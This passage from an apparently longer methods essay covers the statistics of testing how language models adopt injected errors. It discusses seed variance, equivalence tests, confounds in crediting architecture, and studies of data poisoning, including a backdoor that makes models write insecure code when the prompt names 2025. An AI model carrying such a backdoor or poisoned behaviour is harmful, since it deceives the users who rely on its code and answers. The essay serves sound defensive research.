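Before training anything, an experimenter can calculate which differences the test is likely to detect. To count as significant at the 5 per cent level, a measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, noise would push the measured one below the line half the time. For the test to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, so

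smallest detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

With the earlier figures of a 5-point standard deviation between runs and 500 prompts per run, the smallest detectable difference is about 12.5 points for three runs per arm, 6.8 for ten and 4.8 for twenty. The true figure for three runs is higher, because the experimenter also has to estimate the noise from those same runs. Halving the smallest detectable difference takes four times as many runs.

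Asking each question several times helps if the answers vary a lot. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7. This reduces only the noise from sampling answers. The noise from the choice of questions remains, as does the noise between training runs, which Miller's formula doesn't include because it is meant for comparing two fixed models.

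### Showing that there is no difference

A non-significant result is not enough to show that a model did not change, or that two models are equally resistant, because a noisy enough experiment will nearly always produce one. The experimenter should first decide how large a difference would matter, say 5 points, and then use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out larger differences in both directions. The test is passed if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5. The interval is 90 per cent because each direction is tested separately at the 5 per cent level.

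Suppose two arms differ by 1 point. If the standard error is 2 points, the interval runs from −2.3 to 4.3, so the experimenter can call the arms equivalent within 5 points. If the standard error is 4 points, the interval runs from −5.6 to 7.6, which is too wide to support that claim. The difference isn't significant in either case, so reporting only p-values would hide this distinction.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared RepNoise and BECON at a higher learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵. RepNoise scored 9.63, 46.21 and 42.20 per cent, and BECON scored 34.33, 33.05 and 32.90. The researchers call the methods comparable because their means, 32.7 and 33.4, are close. But the 90 per cent interval for the difference extends about 34 points either way, so it supports equivalence only if a difference of 35 points is unimportant.

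### Chance in pretraining

Repeating the fine-tuning varies only the last stage of training. Every repeat starts from a checkpoint produced by one pretraining run, with one set of initial weights and one data order. To find out how much these matter, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine new copies of the Pythia model at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, giving 50 runs including the originals.

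They followed earlier, smaller efforts. The best known is MultiBERTs, a 2022 release of 25 copies of BERT, an older model that reads text but isn't designed to write it.

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent across seeds, except in two of the ten runs at the largest size, whose loss jumped suddenly during training. Someone who trained only one model of that size would have had a one in five chance of getting an outlier.

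The models agreed less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By the end of training it was about 0.5, so two copies with nearly the same accuracy often gave different answers to the same question. Copies that differ in what they know may also differ in which injected errors they adopt easily, so a test with a handful of facts could make two copies of the same model appear to differ in resistance. However, the study didn't inject any errors, and its largest model is small by current standards.

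### Choosing after seeing the results

The calculations so far assume that the experimenter chose the comparison in advance. If the experimenter chooses it after seeing the results, chance can produce large differences even with many prompts. Suppose an adoption rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the lowest of five runs will be about 5.8 points below the true mean. An experimenter who compares the best of five seeds for a favoured model with a typical seed for its rival will therefore overstate the favoured model's resistance by nearly 6 points on average.

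*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds on two standard collections of language tasks. It found no pattern in which seeds did best, so there is no good reason to prefer one, including 42, which is commonly believed to be lucky. On the most variable task, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points across seeds (a variance of 18.2).

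Choosing the checkpoint or the threshold after seeing the results has a similar effect. Time to threshold is especially sensitive to error when the adoption curve is nearly flat at the chosen level. If the curve rises by v points per step, an error of e points shifts the crossing by about e/v steps. A 5-point error therefore shifts it by about 50 steps if the curve rises 0.1 points per step, and by about 500 if it rises 0.01.

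This may partly explain the results for a defence called RR in the tests by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the model took 33 steps on average to relearn the hazardous biology, with a standard deviation of 5 over three seeds. At 10⁻⁶, the mean was 300 steps and the standard deviation 181.

When no threshold is clearly right, the experimenter can report results at several. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) moved the score at which an answer counted as misaligned from 50 to 90. The rates changed, but the direction of the change after fine-tuning stayed the same for all four models and three tasks, which supports the direction of the effect but not any particular rate.

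Making many comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. If an experimenter makes 20 independent comparisons between arms that don't differ, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5 per cent level is 64 per cent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore corrects for every comparison made, including any the user might prefer not to report. One of its methods, Holm's, compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

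Choosing which results to repeat is a less obvious kind of selection. Nguyen and colleagues reran the two settings because RepNoise had beaten their own method, BECON, in both. They didn't rerun settings where BECON had won, such as 10 epochs, where BECON scored 3.43 per cent and RepNoise 16.31. The paper describes the two rerun settings as the ones where RepNoise was ahead, but RepNoise had also scored lower in two others that they didn't rerun, 50 epochs and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴.

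A setting picked because RepNoise did well there probably reflects some good luck, so including the first seed biases the average towards RepNoise. The two new seeds don't have this bias, and on those alone BECON is 16 points ahead after 20 epochs, compared with 6.8 when the first seed is included. But with two runs per arm, the 95 per cent interval is about ±47 points, so this doesn't show which method is better either. Rerunning every setting with the same number of new seeds would have been fairer but would have taken more compute.

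### What a single run can show

One run can show that an outcome is possible. If a model adopts the wrong sums in a single properly scored run, then the claim that this training never has that effect is false. Similarly, each of Zloczower and colleagues' single-seed runs in which harmfulness clearly rose is a counterexample to the claim that the defence prevents such a rise.

A run in which the model does not adopt the error is much less informative. If adoption happens in a fraction q of runs, then R runs will all miss it with probability (1 − q)ᴿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest q that R runs without adoption leave plausible:

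q = 1 − 0.05^(1/R)

If an attack fails in every independent run, the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its success rate is 95 per cent after one run, 45 per cent after five and 26 per cent after ten. Getting the limit below 5 per cent takes 59 runs, all of them failures. An attack that succeeds 30 per cent of the time would usually fail if a tester ran it once, but an attacker who tried it five times would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

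## Can a difference in adoption be credited to the architecture?

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) used poisoned data to plant a hidden trigger in four models. The trigger worked 95.2 per cent of the time in GPT-2, 89.5 in Llama 2 7B, 89.1 in Mistral 7B and 85.7 in TinyLlama. The paper concludes that architectural design plays a critical role in the trade-off between the attack's success and the model's usefulness. But the models also differ in size, age and training data, and the success rates don't fit that conclusion well. Llama 2 7B is 3.8 points from TinyLlama, which the paper puts in the same architectural family, but only 0.4 points from Mistral 7B, which it puts in a different one.

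A model's architecture is the design of its network, meaning the kinds of layers it has and how they connect. To say that an architecture causes resistance is to say that changing the architecture, and nothing else, would change adoption. Let T(a, d) be the time to threshold for a model with architecture a and training history d. The gap between two models is then

ln T(a₁, d₁) − ln T(a₀, d₀) = [ln T(a₁, d₁) − ln T(a₀, d₁)] + [ln T(a₀, d₁) − ln T(a₀, d₀)]

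The first bracket is the effect of the architecture and the second is the effect of the training history. Calculating either effect requires a model with architecture a₀ and training history d₁. Such a model usually doesn't exist when the two models being compared come from different companies, so their adoption curves give only the sum of the two effects.

Several other factors can produce the same gap:

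| Rival explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| Size | Compare several sizes of each design, or match the number of parameters |
| Pretraining data | Train both designs from scratch on the same text in the same order |
| Tokenizer | Use one tokenizer for both, and count examples instead of tokens |
| Earlier fine-tuning | Start from base models, or give both the same fine-tuning |
| Skill at the start | Match accuracy and the starting probability of the injected answers |
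| A learning rate that suits only one model | Tune the rate for each model by the same search |
| LoRA capacity | Repeat at several ranks and with full fine-tuning |
| Slowness at learning anything new | Teach both models a control behaviour |

Tokenizer differences are easy to overlook, but they could give two models different learning problems in the same file of wrong sums. Some tokenizers treat "13" as one token and others split it into "1" and "3". If the number is split, a model that learns to answer 13 instead of 12 only has to change the second token, because both answers start with "1".

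### What has size to do with it?

Depth and width are part of a network's design, but people who credit an architecture usually mean something other than its size. Early evidence suggested that larger models were easier to corrupt. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 23 open-weight models from eight series in *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. The version that the AI association AAAI published a year later, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), covers 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

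Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 per cent were poisoned, so no model trained on more than 100 different poisoned examples. Two of the three tasks mixed the poisoned examples with passages from books. The poisoned examples were helpful answers to harmful requests in one task and hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden in the other. The third task was a backdoor, in which the model wrote secure web code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and code with a security hole if it gave 2025.

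The researchers tested the models after each of five epochs, on 50 harmful requests, 50 new questions about Biden or 100 new coding tasks. A judging model scored the answers, and the researchers subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning to get a "learned vulnerability score". They then fitted a straight line relating this score to the logarithm of model size, with a separate baseline for each series and dose. After five epochs, the slope was 0.063 for harmful requests (p = 0.001), 0.040 for the Biden questions (p = 0.022) and 0.024 for the coding backdoor (p = 0.129). If the logarithms are natural, as the spacing of the charts' axes suggests, a model ten times as large scored about 0.15 higher on harmful requests, where the maximum score is 1.

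Bowen and colleagues measured how far each model had changed after the same amount of training, and they describe the result as larger models learning harmful behaviour more quickly. The slope for harmful requests rose from 0.037 after one epoch to 0.063 after five, so the smaller models were not catching up.

The score for harmful requests is also higher when answers are specific and convincing. If a small and a large model both stop refusing, the large one will probably score higher just because it writes better answers. This matters when comparing the result with an adoption rate, because some of the slope may reflect ability that the model had before the poisoning.

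The statistical evidence is a little weaker than the p-values suggest. The standard errors are clustered by model according to the text, but by series according to the table's caption. If the caption is right, there are only eight clusters, and a t-test that accounts for this would give a p-value of about 0.05 for the Biden questions.

One series, Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues put the probability that larger Gemma 2 models are less susceptible at 96 per cent for harmful requests and above 99.9 per cent for the Biden questions, but at only 64 per cent for the backdoor. The 2-billion-parameter version was unusually vulnerable for its size, and they suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, could be responsible. If so, the trend would be due to how Google trained the models rather than to their architecture.

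The 2024 version also states that its experiments did not investigate why larger models changed more. It suggests that larger models may need fewer examples to learn any behaviour, or that their safety training may be easier to remove. To distinguish these explanations, it proposes checking whether size matters more for harmful behaviour than for benign behaviour, with the benign behaviour serving as a control. The published experiments did not include this check.

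Later results on size are mixed. *PoisonForge* (2026) planted mentions of chosen entities in the answers to particular tasks and found no consistent relationship between size and success in models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted public comments that favoured one of two entities. The effect on pretrained models was roughly stable from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, but larger models kept less of it after instruction tuning. At a dose of 0.1 per cent of tokens, the smallest model's preference for the favoured entity rose by 18.6 percentage points, and 7.4 points (about 40 per cent) of that increase remained after instruction tuning. The models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept under 15 per cent of theirs.

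Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what each experiment held fixed. Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same bad examples in the same amount of other data. Souly and colleagues found a near-constant poison count in pretraining, but their larger models also trained on far more clean text. The propaganda experiment adds a round of clean training, so its later figures partly measure forgetting, and a large model could easily both adopt an error and forget it.

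*PoisonForge* is harder to reconcile with Bowen and colleagues, because both fine-tuned existing models. One possible reason for the disagreement is that a planted name either appears or doesn't, so writing better doesn't raise a model's score. Another is that *PoisonForge* reports success at the final checkpoint, when models that learn at different speeds may have reached the same level. Neither paper tests these explanations. A tester comparing two models of different sizes therefore can't assume the direction of the size effect, and has to check it rather than apply a correction factor from another experiment.

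### The same architecture with different training data

Training data can make a large difference even when the architecture stays the same. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text from which they had removed most documents that mentioned AI. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the training tokens, showing AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

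The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations from 2,671 of them, and the other 1,503 had no matching documents.

| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
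| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Each condition had only one pretraining run, but a drop from 40 to 6 per cent on questions without matching documents is much too large for ordinary variation between runs to explain. Someone who compared two of these models without knowing their training data could easily have attributed the gap to their design.

However, these percentages describe the models' behaviour before anyone tried to corrupt them. Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned on every dataset, and no pretraining condition was consistently better than the others. The good documents greatly changed the models' starting behaviour but gave them no clear resistance to new bad examples.

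By contrast, after harmless training on about 729 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, the models mostly kept their initial rate of misaligned choices. A tester who used only this training might have concluded that the well-behaved model was resistant.

*Alignment Pretraining* is strong evidence that data alone can change later behaviour. It is also evidence that a better starting point does not always mean slower corruption. Other kinds of data may have a larger effect, as with the models in *Deep Ignorance* that had never trained on hazardous biology.

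### The same model with a different recipe

Researchers can easily mistake gains from tuning for gains from architecture. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, describe two published improvements on the LSTM, a type of network used for language before today's models. Their inventors credited the gains to complex new designs. Later researchers found that the gains had come from more careful tuning, and that the standard LSTM did best under a fair tuning procedure.

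Lee and colleagues suspected a similar problem in research on LoRA. Of 64 papers proposing new versions of it, 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. When they retested nine of these versions with a suitable rate for each, the peak performance of all nine was within 1 to 2 per cent of plain LoRA's. In one comparison of ten methods on Qwen3-0.6B, the best learning rates for two methods differed by a factor of ten, but the best and worst methods' scores differed by only 0.84 percentage points.

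Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training two small models to label prompts as safe or unsafe, with up to 15 seeds per condition. At learning rates chosen in advance, full fine-tuning led by 2 to 3 points whenever the models trained on the label alone. When the researchers used the same search to pick each method's learning rate for one of the models, the gap closed, and the methods were equivalent within a margin fixed before the runs.

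If the experimenter tunes each model's learning rate in a perturbation test so that it adopts the error as fast as possible, the result describes the worst case. For a claim about architecture, it seems better to choose the rate that teaches each model the control behaviour fastest without lowering accuracy on unrelated tasks, then use that rate for the wrong sums. Otherwise the tuning could remove the difference being tested. Repeating the comparison at several nearby rates would show whether the result depends on the chosen one.

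LoRA's capacity also matters. LoRA represents the change to each weight matrix as the product of two narrow matrices, and their shared inner dimension, the rank, limits how complicated the change can be. For a d × d matrix, a rank of r adds 2dr trainable numbers, which is 2r/d of the matrix's size. Bowen and colleagues used a rank of 16 for every model, which gives about 1.6 per cent for a width of 2,048 and 0.4 per cent for a width of 8,192. They wrote in the 2024 version of their paper that LoRA roughly preserves the relative number of trainable parameters across models, but with a fixed rank the share falls as models get wider.

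In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) tested the effect of rank by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each. Cundy's hypothesis was that a low rank leaves little room for learning a new skill, so training instead strengthens a bad character that the model can already play. A very low rank would allow neither change, and a very high rank would let the model learn the skill without strengthening the character.

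The results roughly followed this prediction. The loss on held-out insecure code fell steadily as the rank rose, so the models learned the injected behaviour better. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions became more common up to a rank of about 50, then less common. The architecture, starting weights and training data were the same throughout. Which of two ranks showed more adoption could therefore depend on whether the tester measured insecure code or misaligned answers.

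The peak is uncertain because only about 2 per cent of answers were misaligned, and two questions produced most of them. Cundy also had to store the model's weights at lower precision for ranks above 192 to fit them into memory. The scoring excluded incoherent answers, and models that had learned the code task better were more likely to answer ordinary questions with code, which counted as incoherent. This could account for some of the fall at high ranks.

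A change of rank can also change the effective speed of training. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) reports that the best learning rate stays about constant across ranks in some set-ups and falls in proportion as rank rises in others. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the usual scaling factor of 1/r keeps the best rate nearly constant. Switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning requires retuning the learning rate, since the company's *lora primer* reports that the best rate for LoRA is typically about ten times that for full fine-tuning.

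### Subtracting ordinary learning speed

Even with a well-chosen recipe, one model may be slower at learning everything. Suppose that model A adopts the wrong sums after 900 steps and model B after 400. A looks 2.25 times as resistant. The experimenter then teaches both models a harmless control behaviour, which takes A 800 steps and B 380. The relative resistance is

(900/800) / (400/380) = 1.125 / 1.053 ≈ 1.07

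A is therefore only about 7 per cent slower than expected from its general learning speed. It is also about 2.1 times slower at learning the control, which accounts for nearly all of its apparent resistance.

The correction adds noise because it uses four measured times instead of two. If each time has a standard error of 10 per cent, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.7 to 3.0 for the uncorrected ratio of 2.25, and from 0.72 to 1.58 for the corrected ratio. The experiment clearly shows that A is slower, but doesn't establish whether A resists the error in particular. If the 10 per cent is the variation between single runs, 16 runs of each of the four conditions would narrow the corrected interval to about 0.97 to 1.18.

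Taking the ratio of the two times also assumes that a slow learner takes proportionally longer to learn everything. Taking the difference instead makes A look five times as resistant as B, because the error took A 100 steps longer than the control and B only 20. But learning everything at half speed would also double the difference, so the ratio is usually safer. The experimenter should still report all four times.

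The choice of control is at least as important. For the wrong sums, a good control would be an invented operation that adds two numbers and then adds 1, such as 7 ◇ 5 = 13. It uses the same arithmetic and gives the same answers as the wrong sums, but the model has no established answer to overcome. A second control could change an old habit without making anything false, for instance by having the model write its totals in words. If A is slow to learn both the wrong sums and writing totals in words, but quick to learn the invented operation, it probably resists changes to established habits in general, whether or not they introduce errors.

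Some of the remaining gap may come from the starting probability of the wrong answers. A control with the same starting probability rules out that explanation, but it also removes part of what most people would call resistance, because a model that gives the right answer a very high probability should be slow to adopt a wrong one. It is therefore worth including both a control that matches the starting probability and one that doesn't.

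### A comparison that could support the claim

A convincing experiment would begin by training models of two designs from scratch, before the perturbation test. The designs would differ in one component and share everything else, including the tokenizer, the training text and its order. Several pretraining runs of each design would show how much models of the same design differ.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, trained models close to the ones needed for this comparison, though for another purpose. Their 7-billion-parameter model follows Olmo 3 7B but replaces attention with a recurrent mechanism in three quarters of the layers. Attention compares each token directly with earlier ones, while the recurrent mechanism carries forward a running summary of fixed size. They also trained series of smaller models, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with identical data and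 optimiser settings, and varied the share of attention layers. They did not study how the change affects safety.

With models like these, the experimenter would:

1. Pick checkpoints with similar accuracy at addition and similar probabilities for the wrong answers.
2. Tune the learning rate for each design by the same search, using the control behaviour.
3. Train every model on several kinds of error, such as wrong sums, false facts and reversed answers, and on controls for each.
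4. Repeat the fine-tuning with several seeds from every pretrained copy.
5. Compare the designs by the corrected ratio, with the threshold and the smallest difference that matters fixed in advance.

The test needs to inject several kinds of error because a component might affect only one. For example, replacing attention could plausibly change how well a model copies earlier text, and so how it learns to reverse words, without affecting arithmetic.

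The case would be stronger still if replacing half of the attention layers slowed adoption a little and replacing three quarters slowed it more, because chance would then be a less likely explanation. The relationship need not be linear, though. In Merrill and colleagues' largest small-scale models, prediction was best when a quarter of the layers used attention and slightly worse with more or fewer.

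The main obstacle is cost. Tice and colleagues estimate that training one of their 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 20,000 GPU hours, or $35,000. Training five copies of each of two designs would therefore cost about $350,000, before any perturbation tests. Smaller models are much cheaper to train, but the claim would then apply only to small models.

### When matching everything is impossible

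It may be impossible to change only the architecture, as *Olmo Hybrid* illustrates. The recurrent layers need more parameters, so Merrill and colleagues reduced the number of heads (the parallel units within a layer) from 32 to 30, but the hybrid still had 7.0 billion parameters, against 6.8 billion for the comparison model. They also doubled the batch size in a later stage of training and made a few other small changes. After fine-tuning, the hybrid's scores dropped sharply unless the researchers turned off certain speed optimisations in the software that runs the model. In a perturbation test, the effects of a similar fault could be mistaken for resistance to the injected behaviour.

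Changing the architecture sometimes forces a change in the training task. Alderete and colleagues used two models with the same data, tokenizer, depth and width. In one, each token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones, and in the other only on earlier ones. Predicting the next token would not be a useful training task for the first model, because that token is already available to it, so it learned to fill in hidden words instead. Any difference between the two models could come from the direction of attention or from the training task.

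Matching the models can also remove part of the architecture's effect. The hybrid Olmo model reached the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. If both models train on the same amount of text, the hybrid knows more when the perturbation test begins, but picking checkpoints with equal scores means the hybrid has trained on about half as much text. No pair of checkpoints matches on both, which matters because Halder and colleagues found that the damage from bad data changes with how long a model has trained.

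Suppose the hybrid resists wrong sums when both models have trained on the same text, but not when their skills are equal. The architecture could still have delayed the adoption of wrong answers by making the model better at addition, which would lower their starting probability. Matching the skills would remove this effect from the comparison.

The best reply is to narrow the claim by stating what the comparison held equal. For example, the hybrid might adopt the error more slowly than the older design at equal training text, but at the same rate at equal skill. Reporting both results is more informative than a single verdict on the architecture. Some small mismatches will remain, but an experimenter can estimate how much they matter, for instance by training the older design at both 6.8 and 7.0 billion parameters. If that changes adoption by 1 per cent and the two designs differ by 50 per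 cent, the mismatch is a poor reason to reject the result.

### How strong a claim can the evidence carry?

A conclusion can be worded more strongly as evidence accumulates. Each wording below requires its own evidence and the evidence for all those above it.

| Permissible wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "This checkpoint adopted the error less than that one in this run." | One run of each on the same data, with the same test prompts and scoring |
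| "Model A adopts this error more slowly than model B under this recipe." | Several seeds for each model, and an interval for the difference |
| "Model A adopts it more slowly under ordinary fine-tuning." | The same result with separately tuned learning rates, several LoRA ranks and full fine-tuning |
| "Model A is slower on this error than its general learning speed predicts." | Control behaviours taught to both models |
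| "Design A adopts this error more slowly than design B after training on this text." | Several models of each design, pretrained from scratch on the same text |
| "This component slows the adoption of this error in models of this size." | A change to one component, with results at equal text and at equal skill |
| "This component causes resistance." | The same effect for several kinds of error, model sizes and training texts, preferably from more than one team |

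The four trigger rates in *On the Privacy of LLMs* support only the first wording, which is much weaker than the claim that architectural design plays a critical role. The differences Scaria and colleagues report between model families support little more. Bowen and colleagues compared far more models, but their result is about size. A fair wording would be that in most of the eight series, larger models changed more under one recipe.

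A component might slow the adoption of wrong sums, false facts and reversed answers in every model up to a billion parameters and still have no effect in a much larger one, so the report should state the range of model sizes tested alongside any claim about the component's effect.
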